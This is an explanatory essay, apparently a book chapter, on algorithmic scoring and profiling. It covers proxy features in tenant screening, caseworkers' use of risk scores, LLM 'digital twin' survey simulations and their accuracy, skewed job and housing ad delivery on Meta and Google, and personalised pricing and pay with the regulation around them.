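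If the data has a column for recent arrival, the model predicts a 30% chance that a new arrival will be recorded as a late payer and a 10% chance for everyone else, and it doesn't use the address. If the company deletes that column, the address becomes useful. Landlords recorded 32 of the 160 tenants with a short history as late payers, or 20%, and 38 of the other 340, or 11%. With a threshold of 15%, the model now flags 80% of the new arrivals and 20% of the others. Deleting the column weakens the influence of origin without removing it, and moves part of the penalty onto people like Maria, who has only changed flats.

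An organisation can leave a characteristic out of its model and still keep it in its records. This matters because Obermeyer and his co-authors needed the hospital's records of patients' race to find the bias.

Leaving out other features can help more. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on crime, that person has probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer to build up the same arrest record there. A model trained to predict arrests will still give that person the higher score, because they are more likely to be arrested again even though they are probably less likely to commit a crime. Their rule is to drop a feature if, after accounting for the other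 features, it is associated with a higher chance of the recorded label but a lower chance of the outcome that matters, or the reverse.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 features and one with 128 that left out past spending and demographic details. The smaller model selected more patients with at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients, at every programme size they tried. For crime, they had to simulate the true offences, so that result depends on assumptions about neighbourhoods.

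The hospital result is also evidence against Amoore's dismissal of limits on data collection, because taking data away from a model can change whom it selects, sometimes for the better.

### What people do with a score

Amoore argued that officials facing a flag no longer really decide, because they read the answer off the screen. The best direct evidence on this comes from Douglas County, where Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 meetings at which child welfare workers discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The county let teams see the risk score in a randomly chosen share of meetings. In those meetings, the teams discussed the report, looked at the score, and then made their final decision.

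The score changed the decision in only two cases, in which teams had planned to take no action and then saw scores of 16 and 20. Nobody questioned a score that matched the team's view, but when a score didn't match, workers usually explained why the tool must be wrong. They ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". But a 12 meant a less than even chance of removal, since a 20 meant only a 35% chance. The tool displayed these percentages, but the workers discussed only the scores.

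Some of the workers' objections were sound. The score used a family's history but not the new report, so it could not reflect an injury a teacher had just noticed. Others rested on misunderstandings. For example, some workers assumed the tool used parents' criminal records, which it did not. The study didn't follow the children, so it can't show whether the workers' judgments or the tool's scores were more accurate. It also covers one county soon after the tool came into use, and the workers knew researchers were recording them.

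Scores have had more influence elsewhere. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, with little change for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial gaps widened. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) found more mixed effects across 121 US counties. After counties adopted scoring tools, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children but more often among poor children and those at high risk.

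Officials use discretion when acting on scores, but that discretion isn't a dependable safeguard. Doctors could override the hospital algorithm, yet 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random from patients with similar scores. If the hospital had used a model trained on illness to choose the patients predicted to be sickest at each score, 26.9% would have been Black.

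When officials see a score may also matter. In Northampton County, supervisors received the score alongside the case records, while the Douglas County teams saw it only after they had formed a view. Nobody has tested whether this explains the different results, but a county could do so cheaply by showing the same score to some teams before they discuss a case and to others afterward.

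## Language models that simulate a particular person

A score predicts one outcome, which someone has to choose before training the model. A letting agent can't use Maria's score for late rent to find out whether she would pay extra for a balcony. Researchers and companies have begun to build a more flexible kind of data double. They give a language model an interview with a person, her survey answers or a history of her traces, and prompt it to answer new questions as she would. They usually call this a *digital twin*, although it typically has no equivalent of the sensor readings that update an engineer's digital twin as the real engine changes.

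If Maria's supermarket wanted to simulate her, it could do so like this:

1. It collects text about her, such as her answers to the survey in its app, her purchases and her messages to customer service.
2. It puts this text into a prompt, with an instruction to answer as this customer would.
3. It adds a question and the permitted answers, for example how likely she would be, from 1 to 7, to use a self-service till.
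4. The model returns an answer. A program checks that it is in the right format, saves it and moves on to the next customer.

The supermarket needs no examples with known answers, just as GPT-4 needed none to infer traits from Reddit comments. It can therefore have a hundred thousand simulated answers to a new question by the next day.

A simulated answer is harder to trace to its inputs than a simple score. In the tenant-screening model, anyone with the weights could see that Maria's short stay at her address added 0.9 to her total. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) points out that many simulation methods don't specify how a person's earlier answers shape a simulated one. It proposes a method that records which earlier answers affected the simulated one and in which direction.

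### A thousand interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours about their life and views. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey on subjects such as politics, religion and family. They also took a personality test, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

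For each participant, the researchers built five simulations from different material. They withheld the answers they wanted to predict, and dropped 27 GSS questions that overlapped with the interview. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, and these are its main results for the remaining 150 questions:

| Method | GSS answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
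| Sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics, such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from both | 72.8% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row shows that people gave a different answer to about one question in five when asked again. They had been unsure, had misread something or had changed their minds. This makes 100% the wrong target, so Park and colleagues compared the simulations with people's own consistency. An earlier analysis with an older model became famous for the figure "85%". As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this means the simulations were 85% as accurate as participants were at reproducing their own answers. Many readers took it as the share of answers the model got right.

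By that measure, the best simulation now reaches 92% (72.8/79.5), but giving everyone the most common answer reaches 75% (59.3/79.5) without using any information about anyone. A fairer summary is that the interview and survey together close about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, which is a substantial gain.

Most of the gain doesn't require a two-hour interview. Randomly deleting 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor.

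The simulations did less well at predicting how people played the games. None predicted people's choices better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice, and adding interviews and surveys didn't help. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act when money is at stake. This matters to letting agents because paying rent is more like playing the games than answering a survey.

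### The mega-study

The interviews remain private, so other researchers can't rebuild these simulations. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) provides a public alternative with data on 2,058 people in the US, who each spent about 2.4 hours over four rounds answering 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the first twins built from this dataset reached 71.7% accuracy, or about 88% of people's own consistency. The twins also reproduced about half of the experimental effects found in the participants.

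Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then set a harder test. The group, mostly at Columbia University, invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and sharing misinformation. In all, 1,784 of them took part. Each twin, built with GPT-4.1, answered the same questions as its human counterpart, with 164 outcomes in total. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as

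accuracy = 1 − (average gap between a person's answer and the twin's) / (range of the scale)

They also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. This shows whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
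| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the model hundreds of answers about each person made it barely more accurate than giving it 14 demographic facts. The correlation improved more, but only to 0.197. Squaring that gives about 0.04, so the simulated twins' answers accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people. The correlation stayed low with newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best set-up reached 0.232.

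The data probably explain part of the limit. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional model on up to 650 participants' answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well on this measure as a conventional model trained on about 180 people. Using twins this way is useful because it saves a company from surveying those 180 people, but it is far from giving the company a copy of each customer.

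Park and colleagues have since answered some of this criticism. The mega-study had found that the twins' answers were closer to those of a model told nothing about anyone than to the real person's. In the updated interview study, simulations built from interviews and surveys matched the person 73% of the time, compared with 64% for the uninformed model. The two studies used different language models and different questions, so it's hard to tell which explains the contrast. I think crediting the language model alone would go too far, because the GSS questions cover subjects that the interview also covers, while many of the mega-study's questions had little to do with anything in the twins' files.

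*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could use a person's writing to fill in a personality questionnaire for them. In many set-ups, the answers stayed close to those the model would give for anyone, even when the average error was low.

### Right on average, wrong about Maria

An invented example shows how a low average error can be misleading. A supermarket asks four customers of similar age and background how likely they would be, from 1 to 7, to use a self-service till. Simulation A predicts their answers from their demographics alone, and simulation B also uses their shopping histories.

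| Customer | Own answer | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Chloe | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Maria | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Average gap from own answer | | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Simulation A matches the group average exactly but is wrong about every customer. Simulation B ranks the customers correctly, with a correlation of 0.99, but overestimates all of them. The mega-study's formula gives both an accuracy of 0.75 (1 − 1.5/6), about the same as the real twins.

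Which simulation is better depends on its use. The supermarket should prefer A when deciding how many tills to install, because it needs the average, and B when choosing which customers to invite to a trial, because it needs the order of customers. It cannot use either simulation to find out what Maria thinks.

Existing digital twins often get the average wrong too. In the mega-study, their average answers were off by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying only about ten people. Adding more twins doesn't help much, because they all rely on the same language model and tend to share its errors.

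### Stereotypes and missing variety

Simulated people also differ from one another too little. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, 2024) found that ChatGPT could match the averages of a real survey, but that its answers varied too little. In the mega-study, the twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes.

Simulations can exaggerate the link between people's politics and their other views. In the study by Park and colleagues, the average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 among participants but 0.57 among simulations built from demographics. Simulated conservatives, for example, held conservative views more consistently than real ones. Using interviews and surveys reduced the correlation in the simulations to 0.38.

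The polling organisation Pew found a similar problem when it tested synthetic surveys in 2026. The simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). The results were especially unreliable for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*).

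Supporters sometimes suggest simulating people whom pollsters struggle to reach. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that accuracy was substantially lower for less common groups, such as Black Republicans, so the method may be least accurate for the groups where it would help most. They also found that changing the order of the same facts about respondents could shift an overall poll estimate by ten points or more. A campaign could choose the order that produced the result it wanted, perhaps without realising it.

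Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. Richer data may narrow some of these gaps. Park and colleagues used interviews and surveys to reduce the accuracy gap between education groups from 6.9 points to 2.7. The groups differed at least as much in how consistently they repeated their own answers.

### What companies claim and what tests find

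Simulated survey answers appeal mostly because they cost far less than human ones. A ten-minute survey of 1,000 people can cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article by a machine-learning researcher.

The start-up Simile, which three members of Park's team co-founded, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the pharmacy chain CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's AI twins to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile claims an accuracy of 85% to 99%, but the GSS results show that such a figure means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple guess.

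A market-research study by Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs compared simulated shoppers with 9,300 human responses to ideas for personal-care products. The method reached about 90% of the reliability of human surveys, according to *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026). The study tested answers to hypothetical questions, so it doesn't show that the method predicts purchases.

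Polling offers a better check, because elections produce a result. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* (2026) advertises twins that came within 0.7 points of the 2024 US popular vote. That result had already been public for more than a year, so this is weak evidence that the twins could have forecast it. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 of those races, synthetic data typically missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages on the same day.

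Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but its findings fit the academic ones. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less familiar questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. The system also missed by 13.8 points among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans because it pulled both towards an even split. This is the opposite of the exaggeration Pew found, so no single correction would fix both systems.

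Researchers have also begun to test policies and messages this way. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) evaluated Canada's national AI strategy using simulated adults based on an international skills survey. The mega-study suggests a particular risk, because its twins were more accepting of hiring algorithms than the people they represented and found targeted online advertising less intrusive. A company that asked twins whether customers minded being tracked would probably get too favourable an answer.

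### Assistants that remember

Some chatbots build up a similar file as people use them. An assistant with a memory saves details from one conversation and adds them to the prompt in later ones. If Maria has mentioned her missed bill and her night shifts, the assistant can use both when she asks for help with a budget. She may well want this, because it saves her from explaining herself again.

Technically, this is close to the supermarket's second step. The assistant is instructed to help Maria, but an operator could give a model the same notes and tell it to answer as her. Such a simulation might work better than one built from a questionnaire. Park and colleagues cite research in which a model accurately predicted people's later behaviour from records of everyday computer use that those people had agreed to share. But that research doesn't show how well a chatbot's notes would work, or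 that any chatbot company uses them to simulate its customers.

### Consent, impersonation and decisions

Park's participants gave informed consent, received $60 for the interview and first round of tests, and agreed only to academic use of their data. Maria might get no such choice. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) says that data companies already collect through loyalty programmes and repeated surveys is a strong candidate for building twins. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) offers a common data format that can hold companies' own customer records.

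Consent is difficult here even for a careful company, because it can't list in advance every question it might ask the simulation. Maria may have agreed to let the supermarket analyse her shopping without agreeing to let it ask a simulation of her how she votes or how large a price rise she would tolerate. A defender could reply that the supermarket wants only the total, not Maria's own answer. This is a good reply if the supermarket deletes the individual answers, but if it saves them in her file, they become data derivatives like any other.

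The accuracy tests provide little evidence about whether a model could impersonate someone. *Identity from the Outside* notes that matching someone's questionnaire answers is different from passing as that person in conversation, especially with people who know them well. But a fraudster may not need to fool a close friend for long, and the result with shortened interviews suggests that a modest amount of someone's talk can be informative. Impersonation is a plausible danger, but these studies don't document a case of it.

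Researchers who value the method mostly defend a narrower use than the companies sell. Peng and colleagues note that simulations let researchers explore harmful or high-stakes situations without putting anyone at risk. Park and colleagues recommend using them to test questions and study designs before collecting human data, and state that their findings don't establish that simulated answers can or should replace human ones. *Synthetic Personalities* argues that a twin need not be a perfect copy if simulated and real people are close enough in aggregate to be useful. That defence works for choosing between two slogans, where a mistake does little harm and a real survey can follow.

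Simulation works less well for decisions that people have a right to influence. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* argues that even an accurate simulation lacks democratic legitimacy, which often comes from giving a voice to the people a decision affects most. Pew Research Center similarly says that the purpose of polls is to ask real people for their views. Better models can't overcome this objection, because a simulated tenant can't complain, organise or change her mind after hearing her neighbours.

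The failures documented so far are wrong estimates, and the errors are often larger for particular groups. They could already have led to bad products or policies, but the tests didn't follow anyone affected by the results. Harm to a person from her own simulated answers is still only anticipated, but it could easily happen. A letting agent could ask a simulation of Maria whether she expects to pay her rent on time, and treat the reply as her own.

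## Targeted advertising and individual prices

Maria is looking for a better-paid job as well as a flat. Whether she sees an ad for such a job depends on two decisions. First the employer writes the ad, sets a budget and chooses an audience, such as all adults within 20 miles. Then the platform picks who in that audience will see it. An employer can treat men and women alike at the first stage and still reach mostly men, because the platform tends to show an ad to people it expects to respond.

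### How delivery becomes skewed

When Facebook has room for an ad on Maria's screen, its owner, Meta, runs an auction among the ads whose audience includes her. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is a data derivative, the platform's guess at how likely Maria is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants.

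Suppose a warehouse bids $2 for a click from anyone, and its job ad has a quality score of 0.01. The platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. The ad is worth 0.05 in an auction for a man's attention (2 × 0.02 + 0.01) and 0.03 in an auction for a woman's. If the best rival ad is worth 0.04 in both, the warehouse wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. No women see the ad, including those who would have clicked, because the predictions differ by one percentage point. Rival ads vary in value, so real splits are usually less extreme.

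Ad delivery can also be skewed when the predictions are equal. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, an advertiser who bids low will reach mostly men. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) cites an experiment in which ads for science and technology jobs were meant for both men and women but reached more men for this reason.

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) first showed on a real platform that an ad's budget and its content can each skew who sees it. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads and targeted the ads they compared at identical audiences. When they changed only the budget, the share of men among viewers fell from over 55% for ads with very low budgets to under 45% for ads with high budgets. When they changed only the content, some bodybuilding ads reached an audience over 80% male, and some cosmetics ads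 reached an audience over 90% female.

In another test, the researchers made the pictures in some ads more than 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but software could still read the image. Which users Facebook showed each ad to still depended on the hidden picture, so viewers' reactions to it can't explain the skew. Facebook's software had probably classified the image and predicted who would be interested.

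The job ads produced some of the largest differences. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was as much as 90% male and 72% white. Ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for jobs at taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. The researchers placed all these ads themselves and reported the most extreme cases, so the figures don't show how skewed job ads are in general.

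A platform can reasonably defend showing bodybuilding ads mostly to men on the grounds that they interest men more. This defence is much weaker for job ads. If men click on lumber jobs more often, showing the ads equally to men and women will produce fewer clicks for the same money. But under unequal delivery, a woman who wants to work in a sawmill loses the chance to apply because of what other women click on. She also has no way of noticing, because she doesn't see the ads that others are shown.

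Regulators in Europe have begun to treat this as discrimination. The campaign group Global Witness posted real job ads on Facebook and let the platform choose who saw them. Men made up 96% of viewers of an ad for mechanics, and women made up 95% of viewers of an ad for nursery nurses. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent such results, Dotto reported for CNN. According to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, the institute held that showing job ads is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, and that the group's research was enough to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination.

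France's rights watchdog reached a similar decision in October 2025 and gave Meta three months to act (HCAMag, *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*). Meta rejected the ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

### Meta's housing settlement

The United States acted earlier, but only on housing. In 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms relied partly on race, sex and other protected characteristics to decide who saw housing ads. Meta settled the same day and agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. It also agreed to stop offering a look-alike audience tool for housing ads and to build a system to correct skewed delivery. According to the Justice Department, a later agreement on targets for the system put it under court oversight until 27 June 2026.

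Meta's Variance Reduction System compares the people who see an ad with the audience eligible to see it. For each group, it calculates the gap between the group's share of the ad's views and its share of all ad views among the eligible audience. The variance is half the sum of these gaps. If men receive 50% of all ad views among the eligible audience but 60% of this ad's views, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so 10% of the ad's views would have to move from men to women to close the gap. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to reduce the variance.

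Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of identical ads. They declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the correction on. The ads were actually for things like golf and hair products, because Meta can reject undeclared housing ads. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% for the ad without the correction and below 10% for the ad with it.

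Meta doesn't publish its target for each ad, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the results of the corrected ads. This probably makes those ads look a little closer to the target than they were. But averaging can't explain why ads that reached very different audiences without the correction reached similar audiences with it, so the correction almost certainly brings audiences closer to Meta's target.

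But that measure counts views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as equal. It also lets Meta leave some ads uncorrected, and it gives every ad the same weight however many views the ad receives. In a sample of political ads, the most-viewed 19% received 79% of all views. Meta could therefore meet its 81% target for race by correcting only the less-viewed ads, which account for about a fifth of views, although nobody has shown that it does this.

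On average, the corrected ads also reached 9.8% fewer people, and each person reached cost the advertiser 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, both groups saw the ad less. When Imana and colleagues instead split the budget into separate campaigns for each group, they reached more people for less money than Meta's system did.

Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but it has much less effect there. Black users received 60–65% of the views of the hair product ad without correction, 43–44% when the researchers declared it a housing ad, and 55–60% when they declared it a job or credit ad. The test used one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta corrects delivery much more strongly where a court can check.

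The 2026 audit by Corpus and Koenecke examined Google, which the settlement doesn't cover. They worked with a US state agency that advertised help for people starting a business and wanted to reach men and women equally. The agency ran two campaigns that differed only in their instructions to Google. In the first, the agency asked for as many clicks as possible, and men received 55% of the views, counting only people whom Google had labelled male or female. In the second, it asked for further clicks on its own site, and men received 48.6%, with no consistent skew from week to week. Corpus and Koenecke couldn't isolate the cause, though men clicked more often in the first campaign.

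Splitting the budget between men and women cut the men's share in the first campaign to 52.2%, but raised the cost of each view. A cheaper version that also included people without a gender label left the men's share at 54.7%, a change well within the margin of error. So an advertiser on Google can make delivery more equal, but has to discover the skew first and pay to reduce it.

### How a company sets an individual price

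The same predictions can also determine what Maria pays. *Personalised pricing* means using data about a particular customer to set that customer's price. An air fare that rises as the seats sell out is not personalised, because everyone who looks at the same moment can see the same fare.

No file records the most that Maria would pay for a bag of coffee. A supermarket that wanted to estimate it could do so like this:

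1. It shows customers different prices at random and records who buys.
2. It trains a model on the results. The features are the price and each customer's traces, and the label is whether the customer bought the coffee.
3. For each customer, it estimates the chance of a sale at several prices and picks the price with the highest expected revenue.

With invented figures, and ignoring what the coffee costs the shop, the last step might look like this:

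| Customer | Chance of buying at $5 | Chance of buying at $6 | Expected revenue at $5 | Expected revenue at $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, with no other shop nearby | 50% | 45% | $2.50 | $2.70 |
| Hugo, who lives beside a discount shop | 50% | 30% | $2.50 | $1.80 |

The supermarket would charge Maria $6 and Hugo $5. If its file still lists Maria's old address, it will charge her the price it would charge a customer who lives there.

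Many kinds of traces could serve as features. In its first findings on individualized prices, the FTC named precise location, browsing history, mouse movements on a page and goods shoppers left in online baskets, according to MLex's *Wide range of personal data used to set individualized consumer prices* (2025). The US grocery delivery company Instacart tells shops and brands that they can target offers to customers based on how close they live to a competing store, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025).

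A company can get customers to pay different amounts without changing the listed price. It could charge everyone $6 for the coffee and send Hugo a $1 coupon, so he pays $5. It can also change what customers see first. In a hypothetical FTC example described in the National Law Review, a shop profiles someone as a new parent and puts more expensive thermometers at the top of their search results. Each thermometer costs the same for everyone, but the new parent will probably spend more.

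### Who gains and who loses

Suppose five people want to download a film that costs nothing to supply. Ana would pay up to 10, Ben 8, Chloe 6, Dev 4 and Eva 2. A seller that must charge everyone the same has these choices:

| Single price | Number who buy | Revenue | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

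A buyer's surplus is the most that person would pay minus the actual price. The seller earns the most by charging 6. At that price, Ana has a surplus of 4 and Ben has a surplus of 2, while Dev and Eva don't buy.

If the seller knew exactly what each person would pay, it could charge 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. All five would buy, and revenue would rise from 18 to 30. The economic case for personalised pricing is that Dev and Eva get the film, and the combined benefit to buyers and seller rises from 24 to 30. The case against it is that the buyers' surplus falls from 6 to zero. Even Dev and Eva are no better off, since they pay everything the film is worth to them.

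Models can't predict individuals this well, so a cruder version is more realistic. Suppose the seller can only tell that Ana and Ben will pay more than the other three. The seller then earns the most by charging Ana and Ben 8 and everyone else 4. Four people buy, and revenue is 24. Ana and Ben each lose 2 compared with the single price, but Chloe gains 2. The buyers' total surplus falls only from 6 to 4. Imperfect personalisation can therefore help some buyers while hurting buyers as a group.

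Whether it is fair to charge Ana more depends on why she would pay more. If she is rich, the arrangement resembles a student discount, which also bases the price on what people can afford. But if she has no car and no other shop within reach, she pays extra because she can't shop elsewhere.

Competition could protect Ana. A rival that also has no costs could offer her the film for 5, and individual prices would help it find her. But she has to be able to compare the offers, which is harder when she can't infer her own price from a friend's price or one in a review. The economic argument for individual prices is therefore much stronger in markets where people can easily check several sellers at once.

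### Evidence from the FTC and Instacart

In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight firms, including the consultancies McKinsey and Accenture, to explain the pricing services they sell. Its staff published first results in FTC (2025), shortly before a change of administration. According to the FTC's announcement, some of the firms could use detailed consumer data to set individual prices and discounts. The staff gave only hypothetical examples because the agency may not reveal trade secrets. The Record reported that the results did not make clear how extensively each firm profiled consumers.

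Commissioner Andrew Ferguson dissented from the publication, arguing that staff should first establish the effects on prices. He later became chair and closed the study. In October 2026 the agency said it had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the study (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). This criticism is fair, because a firm that sells a pricing tool may not know how a shop uses it. The study is still good evidence that such tools are on sale and of what data they can use.

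The Instacart tests measured real prices. In September 2025, the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the campaign group More Perfect Union had volunteers put the same groceries from the same shop into their online baskets at the same time. Of 437 participants, 193 sent in usable screenshots, covering five shops.

About 74% of the items had more than one price. At a Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost between $3.99 and $4.79, and across all five shops some people saw prices up to 23% higher than others. The total for a basket varied by about 7% on average. Some shoppers saw the same ketchup on sale for $4.99 but with different crossed-out "original" prices, so the discount looked larger to some than to others.

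The researchers then checked whether age, race, sex, income or past use of Instacart explained who paid more. They found only small differences that could easily be due to chance. This fits Instacart's account that it assigned shoppers to prices at random and used no personal data. The test can't rule out all use of personal data, because the sample was small and the survey didn't cover all the data Instacart holds. Instacart also said that brands may use behavioural data to decide on discounts.

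Groundwork Collaborative estimated that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. That is roughly 7% of a year's grocery spending, so a family would pay that much extra only if it always got the more expensive basket. If Instacart assigned prices at random each time, the higher and lower prices would mostly even out over a year.

Instacart ended the tests in December 2025 and denied that they were "dynamic pricing" or "surveillance pricing", according to Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Instacart had advertised the software on its website as a way to grow with "dynamic pricing". The evidence supports its denial of surveillance pricing better than its denial of dynamic pricing. But random price tests are also the first step in modelling what each customer will pay, so Instacart could later have used these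 tests for that purpose.

### The same method applied to pay

A delivery or ride-share company can also estimate the least a worker will accept. Suppose Ben would drive a passenger across town for $7 and Chloe would do it for $10. A company that offers everyone $10 pays Ben $3 more than it needs to. If its records show that he usually accepts low offers, it can offer him $7 and keep the difference.

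A driver's past decisions affect future pay. A driver who accepts a low offer because the rent is due may get more low offers, while the model learns to offer more to a driver who can afford to wait. A shopper can often try another shop, but a driver who relies on one app for most of their income has less choice. Drivers also struggle to tell whether they are underpaid, because trips are rarely alike and drivers don't see each other's offers.

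*Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that the FTC says offers to drivers may depend on opaque formulas that use a driver's phone usage and history of accepting offers. The FTC has not yet found that any company uses such formulas, and there is less evidence for them than for the price differences on Instacart.

On 28 October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices and, for those that use gig workers, pay (FTC, 2026). The companies are Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. Each has 45 days from receiving its order to respond, so the first answers are not due until mid-December. Unlike the 2024 study, this study goes to companies that charge customers directly, so it could show what they do with personal data. James points out that it is a market study and that the orders don't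 imply that any of the nine broke the law.

### Disclosure or a ban

Some lawmakers require a company to tell customers when it uses their data to set a price, and others forbid such pricing.

| Measure | Status | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| FTC policy statement | Proposed on 19 August 2026 | Disclosure |
| New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | In force | Disclosure |
| Seattle ordinance | Passed by the council and awaiting the mayor's signature on 5 October 2026; planned start 1 September 2027 | Ban, for grocery chains with at least 20 shops worldwide |
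| New York City bill | Pending on 5 October 2026 | Ban, for most industries |

The FTC's statement would apply where people reasonably expect that their personal data won't affect a price. According to a summary in a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026), a company that uses the data anyway, without clearly saying so, may be breaking the existing law on unfair or deceptive practices. The privacy group EPIC says the company would have to disclose what kinds of data it used and on what basis.

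New York's law requires less detail. A shop must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", in capitals. If Maria sees that notice beside her coffee, she doesn't learn which data the shop used or whether it raised or lowered her price. EPIC and four other groups told the FTC that disclosure doesn't lower the price or give people a realistic way to act on what they learn. That seems right for a shopper with one supermarket nearby. Disclosure is more useful to people who can shop elsewhere, and it shows investigators which shops set prices this way.

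A ban avoids these problems but has to define what it forbids. *Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands as FTC Previews Activity* (2026), an alert from the US law firm Wiley Rein, explains that Seattle's ordinance would stop large grocers from offering different prices based on data about individual customers. It would still allow ordinary loyalty schemes and discounts open to broad groups. It would not cover prices that change with demand or stock, and it probably would not cover a test that assigns prices at random, as Instacart said its own did.

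The exception for discounts is popular with shoppers, but it could weaken the ban. A grocer could raise the price of coffee to $6 for everyone and give all loyalty members $1 off, which is common practice. But if it used each member's purchases to work out who needs the discount to buy the coffee, and gave it only to them, it would again be charging Maria more than Hugo. The effect of Seattle's ban will depend largely on whether officials treat this second scheme as a conventional loyalty programme.

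According to Wiley Rein, several states have also adopted pricing laws, some of which likewise permit discounts based on personal data. In 2025 the sponsors of a Colorado bill to ban individual prices and wages dropped it after industry opposition. California's senate narrowed a proposed general ban to cover only grocery shops that use personal data to raise prices, and the sponsor then postponed it until 2026. A bill in Congress would cover prices and wages nationwide and let people sue, though it too exempts loyalty programmes.

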